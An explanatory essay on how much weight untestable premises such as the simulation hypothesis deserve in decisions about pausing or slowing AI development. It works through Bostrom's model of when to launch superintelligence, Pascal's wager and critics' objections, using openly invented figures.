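# Weighing arguments about the pace of AI development that rest on untestable premises

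## The question, and the ideas needed to answer it

Suppose a national legislature has to vote on Friday on a six-month pause in the development of the most capable AI systems. The members have heard the usual evidence about what the delay would cost, what safety work researchers could finish in the meantime, and whether foreign rivals would use the time to catch up. An adviser then tells them that our world may be a computation run by another civilisation, and that there are reasons to think the beings who run it would disapprove of the delay. The adviser has no measurements to support this and doesn't claim to have any.

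The vote is a pace decision, meaning a choice that makes advanced AI arrive earlier or later. The adviser's claim is an untestable premise, meaning one that no evidence obtainable before the decision could settle. Other untestable premises concern civilisations elsewhere in the universe, or distant agents whose choices supposedly run in parallel with ours. A member of that legislature needs a way to decide how much weight the premise deserves, which may be none, and to explain that weight to a colleague who disagrees. Rejecting all such premises at once is tempting, and some careful reasoners are nearly as tempted to let them determine the decision because the stakes involved are so large.

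### The pace decisions of 2026

The six-month pause is invented, but real proposals are close to it. In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies, 1,171 by their own count, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the risk that AI systems take over AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down, since each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they did not want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later.

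Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier companies that would include a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to help build later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of only 14 days and has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei still rejects a stop or a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not reach powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible.

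Such a rule would delay advanced AI by less than its supporters might hope. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a forecasting model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that delaying the training of one model by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. So the legislature's six-month pause might delay advanced AI by about six months or by far less, depending on which activities it stops. The adviser, who has a view about what simulators think of delay, should specify how much delay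 that view is about.

Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that wants a much longer slowdown. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, which the group recommends rather than predicts. The delay would require a "verified slowdown" between the two countries, as Axios' *First look* reports, with companies open about everything except the weights, the numbers inside a trained model. Lifland would begin by pausing AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious.

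David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance but makers of small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He objects more to compulsion than to slowing down. In September, he told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down by themselves, and said he preferred product liability to government approvals (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Other opponents fear that a pause would give China the lead.

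### Mundane and arcane considerations

These people disagree about nearly everything, but they argue over the same kind of material: rivals, costs, safety research, what the technology can do. The adviser's argument is of another kind, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has supplied names for the difference. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses "mundane" for the ordinary secular considerations that most educated modern people would understand and would not find outlandish, once they grant the technology. "Arcane" covers all the rest. Bostrom's examples are:

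- anthropics, the study of what follows from the fact that one exists to observe anything;
- simulation theory;
- aliens;
- trade between superintelligences;
- theology;
- noncausal decision theories, which are rules for choosing that look beyond what an act causes;
- digital minds with moral status;
- infinite ethics, the problem of comparing outcomes that hold infinite amounts of good or bad.

Bostrom calls arcane considerations "relevant and important", but his model of when to launch superintelligence uses only mundane ones. He thinks arcane considerations are harder to analyse and would obscure some simpler points if included from the start. A footnote suggests one difficulty with including them, which is that a person's expected remaining lifespan may then be infinite both with and without advanced AI, in which case comparing expected lifespans would favour neither course.

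That is a reasonable postponement for a working paper. A legislature is in a more awkward position, because if members vote on mundane grounds alone, they in effect give the adviser's premise zero weight, whether or not they mean to.

The line between mundane and arcane also depends on what educated people at a given time find weird, and it does not match the line between what evidence can settle and what it cannot. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low needs many years. This dispute is mundane, but nobody will resolve it soon. "It sounds like science fiction" is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the adviser, and "you cannot prove it" is not much better, since it would also dismiss much of the ordinary testimony.

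### Three ways to be uncheckable

No observation can count for or against some premises. One example is the premise that we live in a simulation whose makers hide it perfectly, since we would observe the same things if the world were not simulated. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, the odds on a hypothesis after an observation equal the odds before it multiplied by a ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For a perfectly hidden simulation that ratio is always 1, so no amount of observation changes the odds.

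Evidence bears on other premises but cannot settle them in time. Astronomers could in principle detect another civilisation tomorrow, and every year of silence shifts the odds a little. The premise that less careful simulators made our world also belongs here, because they might leave glitches. But the evidence can be very hard to interpret. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, a paper in the journal *Analysis*, discusses simulations inside simulations. Glitches should become more common at deeper levels, but the number of simulations may also grow with each level, so that most of the glitch-free ones are still at deep levels. Nobody has a reliable way of estimating which effect is larger. If we someday run a simulation with conscious inhabitants, that would count against the idea that we live in a simulation whose limits prevent further simulations, and in favour of the idea that we live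 in one without such limits. According to the paper, such an observation would be equivocal evidence for the general claim that we are simulated.

People can also disagree about questions of principle when they agree on the facts. Two members of the legislature might agree on every fact about the universe, including that a legislature much like theirs on a distant planet faces much the same vote. One accepts causal decision theory, which ranks acts by what they cause, and so gives the distant vote no weight. The other accepts evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by what they are evidence for. She thinks that voting for a pause is evidence that the distant legislature does the same, and she counts this in favor of a pause. More evidence about the universe would not settle their disagreement. Argument might, though philosophers have debated the problem for more than half a century without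 agreeing.

The remedy depends on which of these difficulties a premise has. Waiting may be worthwhile if evidence is on its way, but it is pointless if none can come, and the premise then has to be judged only on how plausible it was to begin with. A member who is unsure about decision theory needs a way to act under disagreement about principles, which data about simulators or aliens cannot provide.

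### Probability and expected value

Nobody can count simulated worlds the way an insurer counts house fires, so "probability" here has to mean degree of belief, which is how confident a person is in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who would pay at most 20 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the claim is true has a degree of belief of 0.2, or 20%. If nobody can ever check the claim, we have to imagine an all-knowing referee who settles the bet. Degrees of belief in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, and the probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability of either one. People who break these rules would accept some set of bets that loses them money whatever happens.

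An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, weighted by such probabilities. For example, the pause might be certain to cause 10 units of harm, through delayed medicines and lost output, and have a 1% chance of averting a disaster that would cause 5,000. Its expected value, compared with not pausing, would then be 0.01 × 5,000 − 10 = 40, which favours the pause.

A dramatic version of the adviser's premise adds a one-in-a-million chance that beings outside our world respond to the delay by destroying a billion units of value. One millionth of a billion is 1,000, so the value of the pause becomes 40 − 1,000 = −960, and the recommendation flips. All these figures are made up, but the flip comes from the billion, which nobody measured and which the adviser could just as easily have made a trillion.

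### Pascal's wager

An old example of this pattern comes from Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician who helped found probability theory. He argued for believing in God without relying on evidence that God exists. Pascal held that reason cannot settle the question and that everyone has to bet, since living as if there were no God is already a bet. The believer gains infinite happiness if God exists and gives up some finite pleasures if not. Any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite reward is infinite, so belief has the higher expected value no matter how strong one's doubts are.

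The adviser's argument also combines a premise that evidence cannot test with a stake so large that the premise's probability hardly matters. The legislature cannot avoid betting either, because if it does not vote, there is no pause.

Two of the standard objections carry over as well. First, Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, so the wager doesn't show which God to bet on. Second, if believing has infinite expected value, so does tossing a coin and believing only on heads, and so does any course of life with some small chance of ending in belief. Almost every alternative therefore has the same expected value as believing, so the infinite stakes don't favor belief. Modern versions avoid this problem by making the prize enormous but finite, though the reasoning remains uncomfortable. The question of fanaticism is whether some finite prize is always large enough to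 outweigh a sure good, however slim the chance of winning it.

### Untestable does not mean improbable

How probable a claim is and how well anyone can test it are separate questions, though Pascal's wager tends to make every uncheckable premise look improbable. Nobody will ever check whether Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, yet the probability that he did is about one half. The claim that a particular ticket will win tomorrow's lottery is very easy to check and very unlikely to be true.

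The separation matters a great deal for the simulation hypothesis, the claim that our world is a computation run by some other civilisation. According to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, which argues against a high figure, Bostrom has put the probability at around 20%, and the philosopher David Chalmers at roughly 25%. Eric Schwitzgebel, also a philosopher, considers the hypothesis highly improbable but still worth taking into account for practical purposes. These are judgements, not measurements, and they vary widely. Still, 20% is slightly more than the chance of rolling a six with one die, and people buying insurance do not ignore chances that large.

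The adviser's conclusion is less likely than 20%, because it also requires simulators who care about the pace of AI and would act on it, and who dislike delay rather than welcome it. Suppose a member gives the first requirement one chance in ten and the second one in two. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1%, which is ten thousand times the one in a million of the dramatic version. At 1%, a loss of 4,000 units would cancel the pause's advantage of 40, and that loss is smaller than the disaster the pause was supposed to avert. The member would also have to count the simulators who welcome delay, and they might cancel the effect entirely. But replying that one should ignore one-in-a-million chances would not answer this version of the argument, because it does not depend on a chance that small.

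## Begin with the considerations that can be checked

Before the legislature weighs the adviser's claim, its members need to know how they would vote without it. The stronger the ordinary case for the pause, the more probable a speculative objection must be, or the greater the harm it threatens, to reverse their vote. If the ordinary considerations are nearly balanced, even a weak objection could reverse it, and members should know that. Weighing the ordinary considerations first also shows which quantities the vote depends on. A claim about simulators that changes none of those quantities gives no reason to vote differently.

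Some considerations are easier to check than others, though nobody can measure the probability that superintelligence kills everyone. New evidence keeps arriving about death rates, safety tests and the speed of research, and members who disagree can argue over it.

Bostrom's mundane model of when to launch superintelligence can serve as the baseline. It takes what he calls a person-affecting perspective, which counts only the interests of people alive now, while an impersonal perspective would also count everyone who might live later. He compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because a patient who refuses the surgery will still die, only later. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a superintelligence that served us well could cure disease and reverse ageing.

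### Launch now or never

Suppose first that there are only two options, launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that the average person has about 40 years left without it. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at roughly that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once, launching gives a longer expected life when

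(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The general version needs four more symbols. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and m₁ the rate after a successful launch. At a constant death rate, expected remaining life is one divided by the rate, so 1/m₀ is 40 years and 1/m₁ is 1,400. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better when (1 − x) × q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀, or

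x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If life is no better and the medicine adds only 20 years, the limit falls to 33%. So the 97% figure comes mostly from the assumption that a successful launch nearly ends ageing.

Bostrom denies that the calculation makes a 97% risk "acceptable". It shows only that expected lifespan is higher when the risk is below that level. One reader pointed out that the formula treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97% of people, a bargain most of us would find monstrous. Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out how gains and losses fall on different people, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology proceed, even when the numbers match. Another reader noted that the formula omits results worse than death, such as permanent servitude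 under whoever controls the AI. It counts extinction as zero and no outcome as lower, so anyone who takes such outcomes seriously should accept less risk than the formula allows.

### How long to wait

A pause is a choice about when, so the model needs time in it. Waiting lets safety researchers reduce the risk, while people go on dying of everything else. Bostrom supposes that the risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls by a fixed fraction g each year. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is then

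E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) × 1/m₁,

where r = −ln(1 − g) is the yearly rate of safety progress in continuous form. The first term is the life a person can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years that follow.

The best date comes from comparing what a little more waiting gains and costs. Call the remaining risk P. Waiting lowers it at a yearly rate of rP. The cost is the chance m₀ of dying in the meantime, which forfeits the prize only if the launch would have gone well, so it comes to m₀(1 − P). There is also a tiny credit, m₁, for the ordinary life lived while waiting. Gain and cost balance when P has fallen to

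(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety improves by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should therefore wait 8.1 months, and someone who starts from 50% should wait 9.4 years. Someone who starts from 5% is already below this level and should launch at once.

In Bostrom's model, the best delay is longest when safety research is neither very slow nor very fast. At an initial risk of 50%, his table gives no delay if safety improves by 1% a year, 9.4 years at 10%, 3.9 years at 50% and 1.7 years at 90%. When research is very slow, people die waiting for improvements too small to justify the wait, and when it is very fast, the work is soon done. If a member argues for a long pause because safety research is barely moving, this model supports the opposite conclusion, at least as far as people now alive are concerned.

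### Discounting and diminishing returns

Two changes to the model favor more caution. One is a discount rate, which makes a year of life count for less the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 40 years we can expect now count as about 18 present years, and the 1,400 as about 33. The acceptable risk in the choice between now and never drops from 97% to about 44%, because most of the added years are centuries away.

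The other change is to let extra years matter less to people who already have many. Few people with forty years left would toss a coin to either double that time or die on the spot, which suggests that they value the second forty years less than the first. Bostrom uses a standard curve on which the value of a life of length x is proportional to x^0.74, an exponent he takes from studies of how people trade off length of life. On that curve, a life 35 times as long is worth about 14 times as much, though value still grows without limit.

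The delays below are Bostrom's, for safety progress of 10% a year.

| Version of the model | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 3% discount rate, life afterwards twice as good | no delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing returns | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

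These rows don't differ much at the higher risks. The results vary far more when safety research is slow. With progress of 1% a year and an initial risk of 50%, the same four versions give no delay, 29.1 years, no delay and 4.4 years. This spread supports Bostrom's own advice not to fixate on the exact numbers. The more reliable finding is that the best delay for existing people is usually between zero and about ten years, unless the risk is very high or progress is very slow.

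### Why a larger prize does not mean more hurry

Arcane arguments tend to involve enormous prizes, which greatly change this calculation when the choice is between now and never. If success meant a million years of life instead of 1,400, the acceptable risk would rise from 97% to 99.996%. With an infinite prize, any chance of success would justify the risk.

In the choice of when to launch, it does much less. Bostrom lets the quality of life after launch grow without limit and finds that the risk below which immediate launch is best rises only as far as

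(m₀ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ + r),

where ρ is the discount rate. Without discounting, and with safety improving by 10% a year, this ceiling is 19.2%. The ordinary 1,400-year prize already gave 18.6%. So replacing 1,400 years with an infinite prize shortens the best delay from 8.1 months to 4.8 when the initial risk is 20%, and from 9.4 years to 9.1 when it is 50%.

With discounting, the best delay depends more on how good life is afterwards, but this effect has a limit. At a 3% discount rate and an initial risk of 50%, the best delay is 11.3 years if life afterwards is no better than now, 6.7 years if it is twice as good, and 4.1 years if it is ten times as good. Even for an infinitely good life, the formula gives 3.6 years.

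When the prize is far larger than anything else at stake, the value of a launch date is roughly the size of the prize times the chance of getting it. Apart from discounting, the size is the same for every date, so only the chance affects which date is best. People who care about reaching the prize should therefore wait as long as safety work raises that chance faster than the risk of dying first lowers it.

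Telling the members that a good future is worth a billion times more than they had supposed gives them almost no reason to hurry. To give them a reason, the adviser would have to argue that delay makes the good future less likely, and that claim needs its own support.

The result depends on safety improving during the wait. If it never improves, r is zero and the ceiling becomes 100%, so a large enough prize would justify launching at any risk short of certain death.

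### Where a pause would do most good

A single rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can't yet study the system they are worried about. Bostrom therefore divides the time before launch into two phases. The first lasts until someone has a system that could be launched, and the second is a deliberate pause before full deployment. He expects a burst of progress at the start of the second phase, when researchers can test the real system and use it to help with safety work. In his examples, risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then 25% a year for a year, then 5% or 10%, and finally 2%.

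Suppose the first phase takes five years, with safety improving by 5% a year. The best pause at the end is 9.4 months if the initial risk is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. If planners could also speed up the first phase, at both of those risks they would skip it and then pause for 1.3 years. At an initial risk of 80%, the best plan is to keep the full five years and add a pause of 2.2 years. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With safety tests, the best plan is to launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't, rather than on a fixed date. He stresses that tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

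A six-month pause today would therefore probably come at the wrong time, on this model, unless the systems that need testing already exist. It could also go wrong in practice. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways, and several of them bear directly on a national law:

- a pause that comes too early looks pointless and makes people less willing to pause later;
- development moves to less careful countries, into secret programmes or into the military;
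- hardware and algorithms keep improving, so that lifting the pause releases a sudden jump in capability;
- the authorities build a control apparatus that outlasts its purpose;
- a temporary pause hardens into a permanent ban.

One reader objected that many items on the list describe failed pauses, and that a successful pause would also stop progress in hardware and algorithms. That is a fair point about pausing in general, but the legislature is considering a particular bill and has to ask how likely that bill is to produce a successful pause. Bostrom gives no estimate of this, and he says his analysis implies no particular policy.

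### Whose lives count

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who credits Bostrom with shaping much of his own thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that its conclusions depend mostly on counting only living people, and that if someone attacks those conclusions, Bostrom can disown them by saying he was merely exploring a perspective. Häggström calls this a motte-and-bailey tactic, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He also thinks the model ignores what people want, and predicts that most people would reject even a 1% risk of extinction in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom has "not a word about consent", he writes, although he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step.

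Häggström makes the paper sound a little more reckless than it is when he mentions immediate launch at a 95% risk. In the basic table, that result appears only where safety never improves, so waiting has no benefit. At the same risk, progress of even 0.1% a year gives a delay of 16.9 years. His other points are harder to answer from within the model. Pollsters could check his guess about public opinion.

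Bostrom answered similar complaints from the researcher Jan Kulveit in the discussion under the paper. He agreed that people might quote the paper in the misleading way Kulveit feared. He would not defend the person-affecting stance as correct all things considered, but thinks it may deserve a place in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views each get some weight. On consent, he said that an analysis of the trade-offs is still useful to a surgical patient, who makes the final decision. The comparison is less reassuring for AI development, which will affect everyone on Earth whether or not they have agreed to it.

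Excluding future generations changes the results a great deal. One reader of Bostrom's paper re-ran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all future generations. At an initial risk of 20% and yearly progress of 10%, the delay before launch grew from 8 months to 11 years, and the risk at launch fell to about 6%. People making this sacrifice would still expect to live about 1,000 years. In every case the reader tried, the delay grew to at least four years.

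If we care about humanity's survival rather than our own, the relevant background danger is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. That is surely far below the 2.5% a year at which individuals die in the model. Suppose it is 0.1%. With an infinite prize and no discounting, immediate launch is then best only when the risk from launching is below 0.9%, and if that risk starts at 20%, the best wait is about 29 years. Any background figure of the same order as 0.1% also leads to a long wait. Bostrom's earlier work on "astronomical waste" reached a similar conclusion about very long delays.

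Not every impersonal model sets such a strict limit on risk. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. But Binder also concluded that selfish actors who value their own survival should take bigger risks, so the gap between impersonal and selfish reasoning remains.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, argued that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. In response to the wider complaint, Bostrom said that governments already take an even narrower view, since they care little about foreigners, let alone people in future millennia. He added that philosophers routinely work out what follows from views they don't fully hold.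 Habryka answered that giving future people less weight is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and pointed to nuclear waste rules that cover the centuries ahead.

Habryka's example is a good test of the model because the saturation result does not solve the problem it raises. If safety improved by only 0.1% a year during a generation's lifetime and the prize were infinite, then under the formula that generation should gamble at once at any risk below about 96%, since almost all of them would die before waiting made much difference. A generation that counted its descendants would not do this. So the case for hurrying at high risk depends heavily on leaving descendants out, and a member who includes them should expect the baseline to favour a longer delay.

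### How far the adviser would have to move the vote

The basic formula can be applied to the six-month pause, assuming 10% yearly safety progress, no discounting and counting only living people. This example also assumes that a launch is possible now and that the pause delays it by the full six months. The pause shortens expected life by about 16 years if the initial risk is 1%, and adds about 27 years if it is 50%. It breaks even at a risk of about 19%, so at 20% it adds only about nine months to an expected life of 1,120 years.

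Suppose the adviser claims that the pause carries some extra chance of losing everything, because the simulators would shut us down. At an initial risk of 20%, an extra chance of 0.07% is enough to cancel the benefit of the pause. At 50%, the extra chance has to be 3.8%. At 1%, the members already have reason to vote against the pause, so the claim doesn't change their decision. At that same risk, an adviser who argued for the pause would have to show that going ahead on schedule carried an extra chance of about 1.2%.

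A claim with a probability of 1%, like the milder version of the adviser's argument, would therefore decide the vote at an initial risk of 20% but not at 50%. A one-in-a-million chance of losing all 1,120 years reduces expected life by about ten hours, which is too little to change the outcome in any of these cases unless the adviser claims that far more is at stake than the lives of everyone on Earth.

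Counting future generations raises the threshold again. With the infinite prize and the 0.1% yearly danger to civilisation assumed above, and an initial risk of 20%, the adviser's extra chance of disaster has to reach about 1.2%, instead of 0.07%, to cancel the benefit of the pause. The 1% claim is just below that. Two members who give the simulators the same probability could therefore vote differently because only one of them counts people who haven't been born yet.

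## Work out what simulators would imply for the pace of AI

The members now know how large an extra chance of disaster would change their votes, but the adviser hasn't explained where that chance would come from.

It helps to make the adviser write the argument out on four lines:

- Premise: what has to be true, and how probable it is.
- Mechanism: how an earlier or later arrival of advanced AI would change the outcome, if the premise is true.
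- Direction: whether that favours going faster or slower.
- Reversal: what change to the premise or the mechanism would make the argument favour the opposite.

So far the adviser has written "we live in a simulation" on the first line, only "disapprove" on the second, and "slower is worse" on the third. The fourth is blank. If the change that belongs there is about as plausible as the original version, the argument gives hardly any guidance about pace, even to someone who is certain of the premise.

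### From a fraction to a probability

Bostrom published the simulation argument in 2003. It assumes that a computer carrying out the right computations could support conscious minds. It also assumes that a civilisation with fully developed technology, which he calls posthuman, could run enormous numbers of ancestor simulations. These are simulations of the civilisation's own history, or of variations on it, detailed enough for the people in them to be conscious. Bostrom concludes that at least one of these claims is true:

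- almost all civilisations at our stage die out before they become posthuman;
- almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations;
- we almost certainly live in a simulation.

The reasoning rests on a fraction. Let f be the share of civilisations at our stage that become posthuman, i the share of those that run ancestor simulations, and n the average number that each of these runs. For every real history there are then f × i × n simulated ones on average. If simulated and real histories contain about as many people, the share of all people who live in simulations is

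(f × i × n)/(f × i × n + 1).

Suppose one civilisation in ten survives (f = 0.1), one in a hundred survivors is interested (i = 0.01), and each of those runs a million simulations (n = 1,000,000). The product is 1,000 and the share is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%. A million may be far too low. *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science* (Greene, 2020) repeats a conservative estimate that one computer could simulate the whole history of humankind a million times every second. With n that large, the share is close to 1 unless f is almost zero, which is the first alternative, or i is almost zero, which is the second.

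According to the "bland indifference principle", if a share x of the people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and nothing you know indicates which group you are in, you should assign probability x to living in one. Bostrom (2025), in *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, defends this by imagining that everyone guesses which group they are in. If simulated people will vastly outnumber real ones, and everyone guesses that they live before the simulations started, almost everyone will be wrong.

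Nobody knows f or i, so a probability such as 20% has to come from guesses about them. When n is huge, the probability that we live in a simulation is roughly the probability that neither f nor i is close to zero. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that enough civilisations survive, and a 40% chance that enough survivors want to run ancestor simulations, arrives at 20%. According to Greene, Bostrom recommends splitting one's confidence among the three alternatives, which gives a probability of about a third that we live in a simulation. Bostrom now tends to avoid giving a number, partly because it could suggest false precision, and speaks of a "substantial probability". Many people tell him that one of the alternatives is obviously true, but they disagree about which, and he thinks many if not all of them are overconfident.

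Progress in AI would change these figures. If we came close to technological maturity without meeting any clear danger, the first alternative would look less likely and the other two more likely. Someone who started with a probability of one third for each alternative and then ruled out the first would give each of the other two a probability of one half.

### Doubts about the number

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) would reject the argument before it produces any such figure. In a simulation, we would have access only to the simulated layer, and our empirical methods would fail beyond it. Schwarz thinks that scenarios of this kind deserve negligible probability before we look at any evidence. He compares them to a café full of angels made of ectoplasm that never interact with ordinary matter, a possibility he can't rule out but doesn't take seriously. He admits that his position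 begs the question against someone who already believes we live in a simulation.

Bostrom answers a related worry by saying that the argument begins by trusting our evidence. If we don't live in a simulation, what we have learned about computing is sound, and the three alternatives follow from it. If we do, the third alternative is true anyway. This supports the claim that one of the three is true, but gives much less support to any particular probability. Schwarz could accept the three alternatives, keep a tiny starting probability for the third, and conclude that civilisations rarely survive or rarely run simulations. He and Bostrom start from different assumptions, and nothing the members could learn before Friday would resolve the disagreement.

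Simulators might also create few worlds that look like ours. Our world seems to have a coherent past reaching back to the Big Bang. Many worlds that a superintelligence could create would lack such a past, and in some the creator would be plainly visible. Suppose there are 1,000 simulated worlds for each real one, but only one simulated world in 10,000 looks unsimulated from the inside. Then there is on average one simulated world that looks like ours for every ten real ones, and the probability that we are in a simulation falls from 99.9% to about 9%. Bostrom's fraction counts only ancestor simulations, which do look like our world, so the disagreement is about whether anyone would want to run many of them.

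Katja Grace, in *are we so good to simulate*, asks why a future civilisation would devote so many resources to simulating people who are mistaken about where they are. One commenter replied that it wouldn't need many, because only one civilisation like ours exists, as far as we know, so a few simulations would be enough to leave us unsure which kind of world we are in. The commenter guessed, with very little confidence, that simulations run for science or trade would make up more than a hundred-thousandth of everything. Even that share of the running time of the computer in Greene's estimate is enough to simulate ten complete human histories a second.

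### Whether the simulators would switch us off

If simulators exist, the best-developed link between them and the pace of AI is that they might end the simulation when our technology reaches a certain point. Any computer inside a simulation ultimately runs on the simulators' hardware. If simulated people build machines that run billions of ancestor simulations, and the people in those do the same, the simulators' program may never finish or may exhaust their hardware. Greene points out that programmers today usually terminate such a program.

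The simulators could instead modify the program, changing the simulated physics so that our computers fail or removing our wish to build them. But Greene thinks they may well be researchers who want to know how history would have gone under different conditions, and results from a world whose laws or psychology changed halfway would be of little use to them. We also couldn't protect ourselves by setting our own simulations to stop before their inhabitants start simulating, because doing so would be evidence that our simulators have done the same to us.

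Greene illustrates the danger with Margaret, a computer scientist whose new program will run millions of simulations of her past. To avoid endless nesting, the program terminates any simulation in which the simulated Margaret chooses to run it. Before starting it, she realises that she is almost certainly one of the simulated Margarets, unless the real one would fail to finish the program or decide not to use it. If she is simulated, starting the program kills her. But if she decides not to start it, it becomes less likely that she is simulated, so she has less reason to refrain.

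One argument for slower AI development starts from the premise that we live in an ancestor simulation run by researchers with limited computing power. Advanced AI would bring forward the day when we run large simulations of our own, which would lead the researchers to terminate ours. But the trigger is the large simulations, not superintelligence, so a law against large simulations would address the risk without delaying AI. Bostrom adds that the simulators could instead stop us from using too much computing power, or end the simulation without ending the people in it.

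What if superintelligence is the trigger after all? Suppose there is a probability s that the simulators end everything on the day we launch, whenever that day comes. In the baseline model, this multiplies the chance of a good outcome by 1 − s on every possible date. With m₀ and m₁ again standing for the yearly death rates before and after launch, and r for the rate of safety progress, the best time to launch is when the remaining risk from the AI itself has fallen to

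(m₀ − m₁/(1 − s))/(m₀ + r).

If safety improves by 10% a year and s is 20%, it is best to launch when the risk falls to 18.5%, compared with 18.6% without simulators. Someone who starts from a 20% risk should therefore wait 8.9 months rather than 8.1. Even if s is 90%, the wait is only 3.6 years, though above about 97% it is best never to launch. Safety research can't reduce the danger of termination, so the extra waiting only gains more ordinary life before launch. Simulators matter much to the launch date only if the chance of termination depends on that date.

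### Alexander's reply

Greene also warned against physics experiments that might reveal whether we live in a simulation, because simulators studying how unsimulated civilisations develop would have less use for a world that knew it was simulated. Scott Alexander (2019), in *Don't Fear The Simulators*, replied to a New York Times article that gave the same warning. He argued that simulators could notice our discovery only if they were monitoring us, so they would know about the experiments in advance and could fake the results. They would probably have run thousands or millions of other worlds and met the problem before. A real civilisation at our stage would also wonder whether it was simulated, so an accurate copy would have to include people who wonder.

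Bostrom agrees with the last point. He would rather nobody ran a decisive experiment, but he sees no danger in philosophical arguments about simulation, because simulated and real civilisations would both have them. Likewise, the legislature would be acting as a real one might if it debated the adviser's claim, or even based its vote on it. Simulators who want an accurate history therefore have a reason not to interfere with the vote.

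Alexander considers it a more serious concern that simulators might end our simulation because it uses too much computing power, but expects that we will have superintelligences of our own to advise us by the time this matters. That answer is reasonable if the danger comes from simulations we might run later, but not if it comes from building superintelligence, because we would already have taken the risk before we could get the advice.

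### What a delay would cost them

Simulators might also care about the pace of AI because it could affect how much computing their simulation uses. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) notes that the effect depends on when the simulation is due to end. If it ends in a fixed calendar year, delaying superintelligence may reduce the computing used, presumably because a world without superintelligence takes less computing to simulate. If it ends when we build superintelligence, delay may increase the computing used, because the simulators have to run the simulation for longer.

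The table shows this for a six-month delay and adds a third possibility, a fixed computing budget. The computing figures are invented, with 1 unit to simulate an ordinary year and 1,000 to simulate a year with superintelligence.

| When the run ends | Change in the simulators' costs | Change for the people inside |
|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | 499.5 units less | The world lasts as long, with six months less of superintelligence |
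| When we build superintelligence | 0.5 units more | The world lasts six months longer |
| When the budget is spent | None | The world lasts about six months longer, with about four hours less of superintelligence |

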